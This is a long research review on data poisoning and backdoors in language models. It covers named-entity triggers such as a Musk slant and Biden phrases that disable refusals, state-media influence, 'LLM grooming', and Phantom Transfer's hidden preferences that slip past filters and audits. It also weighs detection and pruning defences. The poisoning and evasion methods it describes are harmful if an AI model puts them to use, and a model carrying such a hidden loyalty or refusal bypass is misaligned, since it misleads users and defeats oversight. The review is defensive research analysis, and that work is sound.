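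These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found planted preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters even after DPO. Graf and colleagues ran no preference training, so their models had less clean training to undo the poison, yet they lost more of it. A lower dose can't be the reason, because their highest rate gave a single pair about a hundred times the share that each pair received in the earlier experiment. Differences between the tests may explain some of the gap. In the printed examples from Zhang and colleagues, the answer is one sentence claiming that one brand is better than the other at something, which is an easy pattern for a model to learn. Graf and colleagues' texts each gave different reasons, so the held-out texts were less like the poison.

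Both experiments used models much smaller than current commercial ones. If the effect of fine-tuning keeps growing with model size, planted product claims would be a minor worry in commercial models, but a trend across five small models can't establish that it will.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments before training or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare copies of a page from different dates. They did not test these measures.

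### Sudden flips during continued pretraining

Developers often keep a model up to date by pretraining it further on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, used this setting to watch a preference change during training. They took four Qwen2.5 models that were already pretrained, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trained them further on texts about 52 well-known facts. Some of the texts gave a plausible wrong answer, such as a rubber "ball" for what hockey players hit. They scored each question by the difference

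ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(wrong answer | question),

and a preference flips when this number falls below zero.

When 10 per cent of the texts were false, the models preferred the wrong answer on 5 to 9 per cent of items. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the texts were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. (The abstract gives the 55 per cent figure for the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent false, which the results don't support.) In models of every size, preferences stayed the same for many training steps and then shifted quickly to the wrong answer. When all the texts were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 steps.

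This abruptness comes partly from the measure. A score that falls smoothly from +2 to −2 changes sign at a single moment, so any one item will seem to flip suddenly. It is harder to explain this way why many items flip at about the same time. The flat stretch before the flip is a practical problem for developers, because a check on an early version of the model could find nothing wrong.

Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. This is some evidence against the guess by Yan and colleagues that subjects covered by plenty of pretraining text are harder to override, although facts and sentiment may behave differently. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they gave vague answers more often than the planted wrong ones.

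The experiment gives little evidence of how much poisoned text an attacker would need, because the extra training used only texts about the 52 facts. A real update would mix a few false claims into much more text on other subjects. The training also damaged the models. Their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply, and later versions answered requests for an explanation with repetitive fragments. A developer would probably notice this damage before noticing the planted claim about the hockey ball.

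### State media and answers about governments

Governments publish large amounts of free text praising their own leaders, so they are a natural case for testing whether one-sided text about a name has already changed commercial models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied China most closely in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and searched for matching passages in CulturaX, a public corpus of web text. They found matches in 1.64 per cent of its Chinese documents, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this text had spread by copying.

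State media's share of web text varies a great deal between languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media in the FineWeb corpora, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. It made up 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025 but 17.8 per cent of all Uyghur pages. Within English state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking the crawlers. These figures apply 2025 labels to every year, but 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 per cent.

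Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, further on Chinese text and then gave it ordinary English fine-tuning. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's leaders and political system were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same events had a weaker effect. A random sample of other Chinese web text also shifted the answers somewhat, so some of the change comes from training on any Chinese text. The effect carried over more weakly to prompts in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

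Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same question in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, shown in the same language, and picked the Chinese-prompted one as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions about other subjects, they picked it about half the time. With another model as the judge, the figure for questions about the Chinese government was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The study also covered 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their own borders. In those with less press freedom, models tended to favour the government more in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the audits on newer models with the same result.

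The Llama experiment is evidence of cause, but only for Llama and only with concentrated extra training. The comparison between languages shows a difference in commercial models but not where it came from. Companies may train their models differently in each language, and writers in Chinese may praise the government for reasons other than a state script. Censorship also removes critical text, which would shift the balance even if the state published nothing. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them together. That seems reasonable, though how much of the difference state control accounts for is unknown. They also think the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", which separates it from data poisoning.

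Models can treat named leaders differently for reasons other than planted text. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Those refusals could easily come from a company's safety training rather than its pretraining text.

### Deliberate attempts on deployed chatbots

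The closest thing to a deliberate attempt to plant preferences in pretraining text is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says the network may intend chatbots to repeat its content. The researchers who wrote it coined the term "LLM grooming" for such efforts. The article also reports that two other organisations found some major chatbots citing the network.

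A citation is weak evidence of poisoning, because many chatbots search the web while answering and can cite pages that were never in their training data. There is also little evidence that the effort works. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested four chatbots on 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The study attributes the references mostly to gaps in credible coverage, which leave a search with little else to find. Thirteen prompts is a small sample, though, and the result doesn't rule out a slower effect through training.

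Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case of someone deliberately poisoning a deployed model so that an ordinary name triggers a planted behaviour. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish the training records that could confirm such a case, so the lack of documentation is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

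## A named person and his aliases: the entity-steering models of ToxScreen

People outside the company that trained a model usually can't search its training data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied how much such people could learn from the finished model. They poisoned about 800 models, built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and then tried to recover the triggers. They assumed a defender who can inspect the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but who has no training data or clean copy for comparison and doesn't know whether the model was poisoned.

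Most of the 800 models respond to an added word or phrase, and two of the experiments use names. One makes a model speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned. In the other, phrases that refer to Joe Biden stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

### Negative answers about Elon Musk

Hughes and colleagues had Claude write prompts about Musk and negative answers to them. The prompts call him by his name or by an alias such as "Elon" or "the Tesla CEO", and they contain no added marker. A second set of prompts covers other subjects and has neutral answers. The training data also includes ordinary requests from Alpaca's training set, which preserve the model's general ability.

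Claude wrote the prompts in eight categories: direct, comparative, domain, historical, recommendation, tangential, adversarial and instructional. Hughes and colleagues don't define them, but most of the labels are clear. A direct prompt presumably asks about Musk himself, a comparative one compares him with somebody else, and a tangential one only touches on him. The neutral prompts cover the same eight categories, so only the person predicts the hostile answer, not the form or purpose of the question. Wan and colleagues had found something similar with tasks, where the effect of "James Bond" spread reliably only when the poisoned examples covered many of them.

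To measure success, a language model reads each answer and labels its sentiment towards Musk as negative, neutral or positive, or as "NA" if the answer doesn't discuss him. Criticism of his companies counts as criticism of him. The attack success rate is then

ASR = N(negative) / [N(negative) + N(neutral) + N(positive)],

where each N is a number of answers. The "NA" answers drop out, so a gloomy answer about something else doesn't count as a success.

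The test used 60 new prompts that name Musk and 100 that don't mention him. The table gives the strongest result for each model. The last column comes from another set of ToxScreen models, in which a trigger such as the added word "pls" makes the whole answer strongly negative, whatever its subject.

| Model | Parameters | Negative about Musk, prompt names him (%) | Negative about Musk, prompt doesn't mention him (%) | Negative answer to any request, other triggers (%) |
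|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 95 | 0 | 83 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 63 | 0 | 85 |
| OLMo-3 | 7 billion | 92 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 97 | 0 | 71 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 55 | 0 | 75 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 100 | 0 | 8 |

The attack worked on every model, but model size explains none of the variation. The figure of 55 per cent for Gemma-3 comes from 60 test prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 67 per cent, still far below the figures above 90. The general negative tone failed almost completely on OLMo-3 and the largest Llama, where the slant on Musk worked best or nearly best. Hughes and colleagues give no reason. Pretraining may have already exposed these models to plenty of criticism of Musk, so the later training only had to make it the default, whereas they would have seen few effusively gloomy answers to questions about cooking.

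Most ToxScreen models trained on data that was 10 per cent poisoned, a hundred times a rate that had been enough to slant Alpaca against Biden. But the training sets had at most 500 neutral examples and 500 ordinary ones, so 10 per cent is no more than about 110 poisoned examples, compared with 52 in Alpaca. The rate is high mostly because there was little clean data. The experiment shows that models of all these sizes can learn the slant, but it gives little evidence about whether an outsider could plant it in a full-sized training set.

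The table has no result for an unpoisoned model answering the same 60 questions, and some of that model's answers would surely be negative, since Musk is controversial. The rates near zero in the fourth column also don't establish that the poisoned model is hostile only to Musk. The judge counts only negativity towards him, so a model that had become hostile to every well-known businessman would score the same. Contrast prompts about Jeff Bezos, for example, scored for negativity towards Bezos, would settle this.

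In the main text, Hughes and colleagues name Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, as the judge. In the appendices, however, they explain that they used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the headline success rates and the cheaper Llama model for the search described below, which produced far too many answers to judge with a paid service. They state that both judges measure the same thing but don't report how often the two agree.

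### From "President Biden" to Donald Trump

In the Musk experiment, Hughes and colleagues tested the model with new questions but apparently no new way of referring to him, since they mention no alias held out for testing. In the Biden experiment, they added phrases such as "President Biden" to the poisoned prompts and then tested the model with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data.

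The model learns to comply with harmful requests that a chatbot would normally refuse, rather than to express a sentiment, when a Biden phrase accompanies them. The requests themselves aren't about Biden, so the name is used like an inserted string. On the models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, these phrases and the added word "pls" produced compliance with between 72 and 82 per cent of harmful requests. The same models complied with 23 and 45 per cent when there was no trigger, so the training had damaged their refusals.

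"Joe Biden" is a fairly easy test of held-out phrasing, however. It shares a word with every poisoned phrase that Hughes and colleagues list, so a model that had only learned to react to "Biden" or "Joe" would pass. Names that were not in the poisoned phrases are more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the payload, in up to 97 per cent of cases. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised from the poisoned phrases to prominent American political figures.

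The leak is probably real, but the 97 per cent figure exaggerates it, because Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests 53 per cent of the time even with the median random string added. The conclusion about political figures also rests on two men who, like Biden, were US presidents, and some of the phrases for them may have included the title "President". Results for a senator, a foreign leader and a footballer would show whether the model had learned "American president", "politician" or simply "famous name".

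By contrast, the slant on Biden that Yan and colleagues trained into a model had hardly affected its answers about Trump. The experiments differ in payload, poisoning rate, model, and whether the request was about the person, so the cause of the difference can't be determined by comparing them.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, come closer to isolating one. They trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour one unnamed politician in a narrow set of circumstances, and tested each model on 100 conversations about other politicians. When the training data included conversations in which similar politicians got no special treatment, the payload appeared in at most one of the 100. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model without those conversations, it appeared in 19. It appeared most often with the politicians who most resembled the target, and the rate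 for individual politicians ranged from none of 11 conversations to 9 of 17. Lamerton and Roger's automatic judge overcounted the payload in these cases, and they think the true number is nearer 13 than 19, which is still clearly more than one.

The trigger that a model learns is therefore better described as a region of meaning than as a name. The poisoned examples put some points inside the region, and the clean examples put others outside it. Elsewhere, the model generalizes from similarities between people that it learned in pretraining, which an attacker can't inspect in somebody else's model. An attacker can set part of the boundary but can't foresee every related name that users will mention. Each unintended name that sets off the backdoor gives defenders another chance to find it. A tester who tried only Trump's name would have found the backdoor planted with Biden's.

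### Other wordings and other languages

Wan and colleagues never tested variants of "James Bond", but Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, using newer models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They used the same collection of tasks with wrongly labelled examples and measured errors on classification tasks absent from training. On Llama-3.2-3B, the full name produced the payload in 87 per cent of cases, "James" alone in 43 per cent and "Bond" alone in 41 per cent. An unrelated pair of names produced it about 20 per cent of the time, so each half of the name had an effect, but a much smaller one than the full name.

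"Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also had a noticeable effect, though a weaker one than the original. "Jim" is short for "James", but "Bind" has nothing to do with the spy. Sivapiromrat and colleagues explain both results by closeness in the embedding space, the model's numerical representation of tokens, where tokens that look alike often lie close together, as related ones do. Reversing the order to "Bond James" reduced the effect considerably. In these small models, which variants of a name work as triggers seems to depend at least as much on the form of the words as on the man they refer to.

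Triggers that express an idea rather than name an entity can tolerate a good deal of rewording. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to give harmful answers after an instruction containing "it looks like a duck". The trained wording produced such answers 17.5 per cent of the time, and "it quacks like a duck" produced them 23.8 per cent of the time. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o to refuse requests that ended with the sentence "I like this topic." The refusal rate stayed above 95 per cent with four paraphrases of that sentence. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the planted ones could also set off the payload, so some of this tolerance may come from a model that has become easy to set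 off in general.

He et al. also provide the best evidence on names in other languages. They translated about a thousand requests mentioning Barack Obama into French or Chinese and paired them with refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on these and 4,000 ordinary examples in the same language, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Both models refused requests about Obama almost every time in the other languages tested, including those with different scripts. A trigger based on a topic, sport, transferred just as well.

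This transfer seems to need a model that handles the languages well. With inserted triggers on BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, He and colleagues got the weakest transfer to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which they attribute to the absence of those languages from BLOOM's pretraining data. Other attempts have mostly failed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simplified version of the experiment on three models, with a success rate of 0 per cent in all 24 combinations of model, method and language pair. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025) found no clear transfer of a single-word trigger on Llama-3.1-8B, and on Gemma-7B the strength of the transfer depended heavily on the amount of poison. A name may transfer better than an ordinary word because it refers to the same person in every language and often sounds similar.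 But nobody has compared the two on the same model, and the OpenAI models that He and colleagues used are now at least two years old.

The evidence is weakest for requests that refer to Musk only indirectly. One ToxScreen example is a request to explain what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla relies on them. The request doesn't name Musk, but the poisoned answer brings up "the owner", his missed deadlines and his erratic management. This kind of spread would matter to ordinary users, who ask about cars and rockets more often than about Musk. Hughes and colleagues give no success rate for such requests because all 60 of their test prompts name Musk.

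### Searching a finished model for a name

The simplest search in ToxScreen, the token look-up, adds one candidate string at a time to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the payload appears. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens with the planted trigger among them, and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender would have neither advantage. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

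They also tried methods that build a string step by step, using the model's gradients to choose each change. These never found a planted trigger, only jailbreak strings, which work whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

Neither kind of search suits an entity trigger. Both attach a string to requests about other things, but the Musk models respond to what a request is about. Adding "Musk" to a question about bread is unlikely to make the model discuss him, and an answer that doesn't discuss him can't contain the payload. The judge is also an obstacle because, in the look-up on the Musk models, it had to rate negativity towards Musk. Whoever ran the search therefore had to know the target already, and in this attack the target is also the trigger. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the attack as invisible to token-level search and to any defender who doesn't already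 suspect the entity.

For the Biden phrases a search is possible, because the payload is recognisable whoever the name belongs to. Hughes and colleagues also developed a measure that helps to separate a planted trigger from a jailbreak. They first define

B(θ, x) = ⟨h(θ, x), d⟩,

where θ stands for the model's weights, x is the input, h is the model's internal state at one layer, and d is a direction in that state which earlier research had linked to refusing. B is large when the model is preparing to refuse. They then calculate how sensitive B is to the weights and the input together, by taking the mixed second derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x, a large matrix, and its largest singular value σ₁, the most that the matrix can stretch any input direction. For a candidate string c they compare

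ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

When a model refuses a request normally, its refusal mechanism is active and σ₁ is large. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around that mechanism, so σ₁ collapses and ρ is far below 1. Most jailbreak strings get compliance without such a collapse. Phrases for Biden, Trump and Obama all reduced σ₁ to between 0.14 and 0.22 of its normal value, well below the threshold of 0.70 that Hughes and colleagues use. A defender could not tell from this which president the attacker had chosen, but for most purposes it would be enough to know that names of American presidents disable the model's refusals.

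A search can also work without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning amplifies some tokens, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models and picks the token whose score stands out most. It found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 backdoors.

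All 14 were in models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and the triggers were odd two-word phrases such as "Quartz ledger". The method needs the original model, which ToxScreen's defender doesn't have. Khilar also notes that it works least well on triggers made of common tokens. A well-known name is probably hard to detect for the same reason, since it may appear often in harmless training data. A topic such as sport has no single token to find.

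Questioning the model doesn't work much better. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting their models to reveal the planted loyalty, such as asking directly or beginning the model's answer for it. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name couldn't get any of the models to reveal it, even when they knew the circumstances that activated the payload. When they knew the name, the best method succeeded 17 per cent of the time on one model, and most did worse.

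A defender could still guess names. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found their "Twitter" trigger by working through a list of 40 companies, and a longer list would not take much computation. Asking 60 questions about each of a thousand public figures would need only 60,000 answers per model, while the token look-up needs about 3.6 million (24,000 candidates on 150 prompts). Lamerton and Roger point out that the number of queries multiplies when the payload also depends on another condition, because the auditor then has to try every name with every condition. The Musk models have no such condition, but telling a planted slant from an ordinary one would be harder than guessing the name.

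### Pruning and a truthfulness test

If a backdoor occupies a small, separate part of the network, pruning (deleting some of a model's components or setting some of its weights to zero) might destroy it before the model loses its general ability. Hughes and colleagues tested this with five pruning methods, removing up to 90 per cent of the components or weights. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25.

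Removing components worked to some extent against the backdoors that suppress refusals. Removing half of the attention heads, which move information between words, cut the success rate from about 21 to 10 per cent, and the models kept around three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general ability. The method failed against the sentiment backdoors. Removing half of the components cut their success rate from 46 to 26 per cent, but the MMLU score also fell, from 0.58 to about 0.44. With 90 per cent removed, the MMLU score was no better than guessing and the rate of negative answers had risen to between 61 and 81 per cent.

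Hughes and colleagues infer that the sentiment backdoor is spread through the network at least as widely as general ability. This is plausible, because any language model can already write negatively, and the training may only change when it does so. The rise at 90 per cent is weaker evidence, because a model that has lost its general ability probably produces broken text, which a judge looking for strong negativity may misread. Hughes and colleagues don't report separate pruning results for the Musk models, whose payload is also a tone.

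Poisoning changed the average score over four standard tests by no more than about 2.5 percentage points, but it moved scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, by up to 10 points. The backdoors that suppress refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while the sentiment backdoors and the slant on Musk raised it. Hughes and colleagues don't explain the rise. Perhaps a model trained to find fault is also more likely to reject popular myths.

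They suggest that defenders could watch for such shifts. But they measured each shift against a matched model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and the defender they assume has no such model. A developer who tests before and after fine-tuning could make a similar comparison, but might well welcome a higher truthfulness score without asking what caused it.

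## Training answers that never mention the name: Phantom Transfer

The poisoned examples about Musk and Biden named the man or alluded to him, so a developer who guessed the target could search the training data for it. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues kept the trigger phrase out of their examples, but this made the attack weaker and left the examples in broken English. A newer method uses short, fluent and mostly correct answers, and models trained on them come to favour a person or thing that the answers never mention.

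### Subliminal learning

The method grew out of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual set-up. Experimenters tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, although its training data contained nothing about animals. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B.

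An attacker could do little with this, because it worked mainly when teacher and student began as the same pretrained model. When a Qwen model learned from numbers GPT-4o had written, the effect almost disappeared.

### Short answers from a slanted teacher

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary requests and answers. The requests came from Alpaca's training set, which Yan and colleagues had also used. The teacher was either GPT-4.1 or the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma-3. Draganov and colleagues instructed it to favour a chosen entity and to answer in as few words as possible. The results below come from the paper's revised version.

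The researchers then removed every answer that hinted at the entity. They first discarded answers that matched any of about 100 patterns per entity, some very broad. The patterns for Ronald Reagan, for instance, included "freedom" and "tax". GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated each remaining answer three times for any sign of favour towards the entity, and the researchers discarded any answer with a rating above zero. The answers left included temperature conversions, corrected sentences and one-line definitions. They also made a clean control set by giving the same teacher only the instruction to be brief.

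To a reader, the poisoned set looks like training data that teaches brevity, and it does teach brevity. GPT-4.1's average reply to a standard set of prompts shrank from 273 characters to 33 after training on the poisoned data and to 32 after training on clean data.

In the main experiments, the slanted teacher wrote every training example, so the poisoning rate was 100 per cent. The results therefore apply to a developer who adopts a whole published dataset to make a model more concise, but they are little evidence of what an outsider could do by slipping a few dozen examples into someone else's data.

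Draganov and colleagues asked each student 50 variants of "Name your favourite…", with answers limited to five words. The questions were about religions for Catholicism, presidents for Reagan, historical leaders for Stalin and countries for the United Kingdom. The attack success rate is the share of answers that name the entity. The entity is therefore the payload, and the closest thing to a trigger is a question about favourites in its category. A broader measure also counts related answers, such as Christianity for Catholicism. The researchers asked about the model's least favourite religion or president to check that it hadn't simply become more likely to say the name.

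The experiments measured only these short choices. A model that calls Reagan its favourite president would probably also write about him more warmly, but the researchers did not test its longer answers about his record.

### Four entities, many students

The table gives the percentage of answers that named the entity. Students trained on the clean short answers named it at most 2 per cent of the time.

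| Teacher | Entity | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Catholicism | 80 | 66 | 62 | 42 |
| Gemma-3 | Reagan | 84 | 76 | 92 | 74 |
| Gemma-3 | Stalin | 16 | 65 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 | United Kingdom | 44 | 46 | 34 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 96 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 92 | 42 | 34 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 90 | 62 | 10 | 28 |

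The preference passed between models from different companies, which had mostly not happened in subliminal learning. It may still help if the student and teacher start from the same model. When GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, the success rate, averaged over the four entities, was 70 per cent for GPT-4.1 itself and between 14 and 35 per cent for the other three students. Gemma-3 had no such advantage when trained on its own answers. Draganov and colleagues report an average of 51 per cent over all 32 runs, but their full table averages 44 per cent, and the 51 matches only the 16 runs with Gemma-3 as the teacher.

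GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective set of pro-Stalin answers. Draganov and colleagues suggest that its safety training may keep it from adopting the persona. Its data may even have had the opposite effect. After training on that data, GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its least favourite leader in 27 per cent of answers, compared with 9 per cent after clean training.

The broader count accepts every answer that the narrow one does, so it can't be lower on the same answers, but for Reagan it sometimes is lower. After one of the defences described below, GPT-4.1 scored 60 per cent on the narrow count and 44 per cent on the broader one. The two counts must come from separate sets of answers, and gaps of that size suggest an uncertainty of ten points or more in any single figure.

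Three more student models learned from 20,000 of Gemma-3's answers. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96 per cent of the time and Catholicism 12 per cent, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6 per cent of the time and Catholicism 38 per cent. An attacker would struggle to predict which preference a given model would pick up.

The poisoned training also made most of the students worse at other tasks, which would be easier to notice than the preference. On MMLU-Pro, a variant of the MMLU exam on which guessing scores about 10 per cent, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56 per cent after training on Gemma-3's clean answers and between 23 and 36 per cent after training on the poisoned ones. The Gemma-3 student fell from 43 per cent to between 9 and 27. GPT-4.1's poisoned answers lowered scores much less. A developer would need a comparable clean dataset to see that the slant of the answers, rather than their brevity, had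 caused the drop.

Draganov and colleagues also tried 30 public figures, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the teacher and three sizes of Gemma-3 as students. On the largest student (27 billion parameters), 23 of the 30 figures gained, but only 11 gained ten points or more. Neil Armstrong gained 54 points and Nelson Mandela 48, while George Orwell, Angela Merkel and Al Capone showed no change. On each of the two smaller students, six figures gained ten points or more. Figures the model already favored tended to gain more, though less clearly in the largest student.

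The questions probably account for part of the spread. Half of them asked for the most admirable or remarkable person of any kind, and the rest for the greatest explorer, scientist, general and so on. None asked for a favourite president, and Barack Obama gained at most 8 points. Reagan's much higher scores come from questions that had only a few dozen possible answers.

### What the filters caught

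Draganov and colleagues then tested defences that a developer who suspects the data might use. Since all of the data was poisoned, the share that a filter flags is also the share of the poison that it finds. The table gives that share for the Gemma-3 datasets, as a range over the four entities. It also gives the attack's success rate after each defence, averaged over four student models and four entities.

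| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged (%) | Answers naming the entity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a random tenth of the data | – | 55.7 |
| Unusual word counts, against ordinary Alpaca answers | 4.1–5.1 | 51.6 |
| Unusual word counts, against the clean control set | 4.3–5.4 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.1-mini, not told of the attack | 0.1–1.2 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.1-mini, told the method and the entity | 1.4–5.8 | 47.7 |
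| GPT-5.1-mini rewrites every answer | – | 35.9 |

No filter flagged more than about 6 per cent of the poisoned answers. On the clean set, the word-count filter flagged 3.6 per cent and the uninformed GPT-5.1-mini 7.8 per cent, so the filters flagged poisoned answers no more reliably than clean ones. Rewriting every answer weakened the attack more than any filter did, but the student models still named the entity far more often than the 0.25 per cent average after clean training.

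The same kinds of filter caught conventional poison. Word counts and GPT-5.1-mini both found every example containing "BadMagick", an inserted trigger string from an earlier benchmark. When told what to look for, GPT-5.1-mini found every poisoned example in a dataset that gives a model the persona of Hitler and in another built around Israeli dishes. Word counts caught every poisoned example in the first dataset and none in the second. The larger GPT-5 removed all 1,035 examples of each of two attacks that hide answers in a code of harmless phrases, and kept every clean example.

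However, the comparison puts the filters at a slight disadvantage, because Draganov and colleagues had already used GPT-5.1-mini, with similar instructions, to remove suspicious answers when they made the dataset. Their defence used the same model to look for any that remained. A different or stronger judge might find more, but it would have to find far more to matter.

They also tried four methods that turn each example into a list of numbers and look for unusual clusters or outliers. After these, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the entity between 30 and 82 per cent of the time. A stronger defence used a classifier trained on real poisoned examples of all four entities, examples that no developer would have. It sorted examples into five classes with 40 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Discarding everything it didn't label clean stopped the Stalin attack, whose examples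 it recognised best, but the other three attacks still succeeded between 34 and 56 per cent of the time. The answers therefore carry some trace of the entity, but it is usually too faint to sort one answer from another.

### When Reagan raises a preference for Catholicism

In a second version, the preference appears only under a condition. The researchers told Gemma-3 to favour Reagan when rewriting the requests and Catholicism when answering them. They filtered out references to both and mixed 25,000 of the remaining examples with 25,000 clean ones. They then asked each student for its favourite religion, sometimes asking "in the context of" something else.

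All four students named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States raised the rate less, and mentioning robotics or jazz raised it even less. The effect persisted despite filtering by the informed GPT-5.1-mini and the rewriting of every answer. The researchers had removed Reagan's name from the training data, so even "Ronald Reagan" was a held-out phrasing.

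The trigger again seems to cover a range of related topics, with Reagan near the centre and other American themes further out. The test included no other president, so it can't show whether the trigger is Reagan or American presidents in general, and in ToxScreen the effect of the Biden phrases had spread to other presidents. The reverse version, with Catholic themes as the trigger and Reagan as the preference, worked much worse. Few people would ask for a favourite religion in the context of Reagan, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such a condition, but not how often ordinary users would trigger it.

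The condition also made the models harder to expose by questioning. Draganov and colleagues asked the models questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off. With the plain pro-Reagan version, GPT-5 flagged all four models in every trial, compared with 30 per cent of trials for an unpoisoned Gemma-3. But its explanations mentioned Reagan in at most 40 per cent of trials for any model, and never for two of the four. With the conditional version, it flagged GPT-4.1 in 20 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 Mini in 10, OLMo-2 in none and Gemma-3 in 80, compared with 10 for the unpoisoned model, and it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

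The success with the plain version is not surprising, because one of the questions, "What's your favorite thing?", is close to the test for the planted preference. The only unpoisoned model in the comparison was also a Gemma-3, so the other three had no baseline. Petri, an automated tool that has one model question another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one in either version.

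### Number or share

Draganov and colleagues tested whether a poisoner needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the data, using Gemma-3 with Catholicism as the target. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which has the same 40% share of poison. The researchers conclude that the share matters.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger string. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per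 cent of the largest's. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

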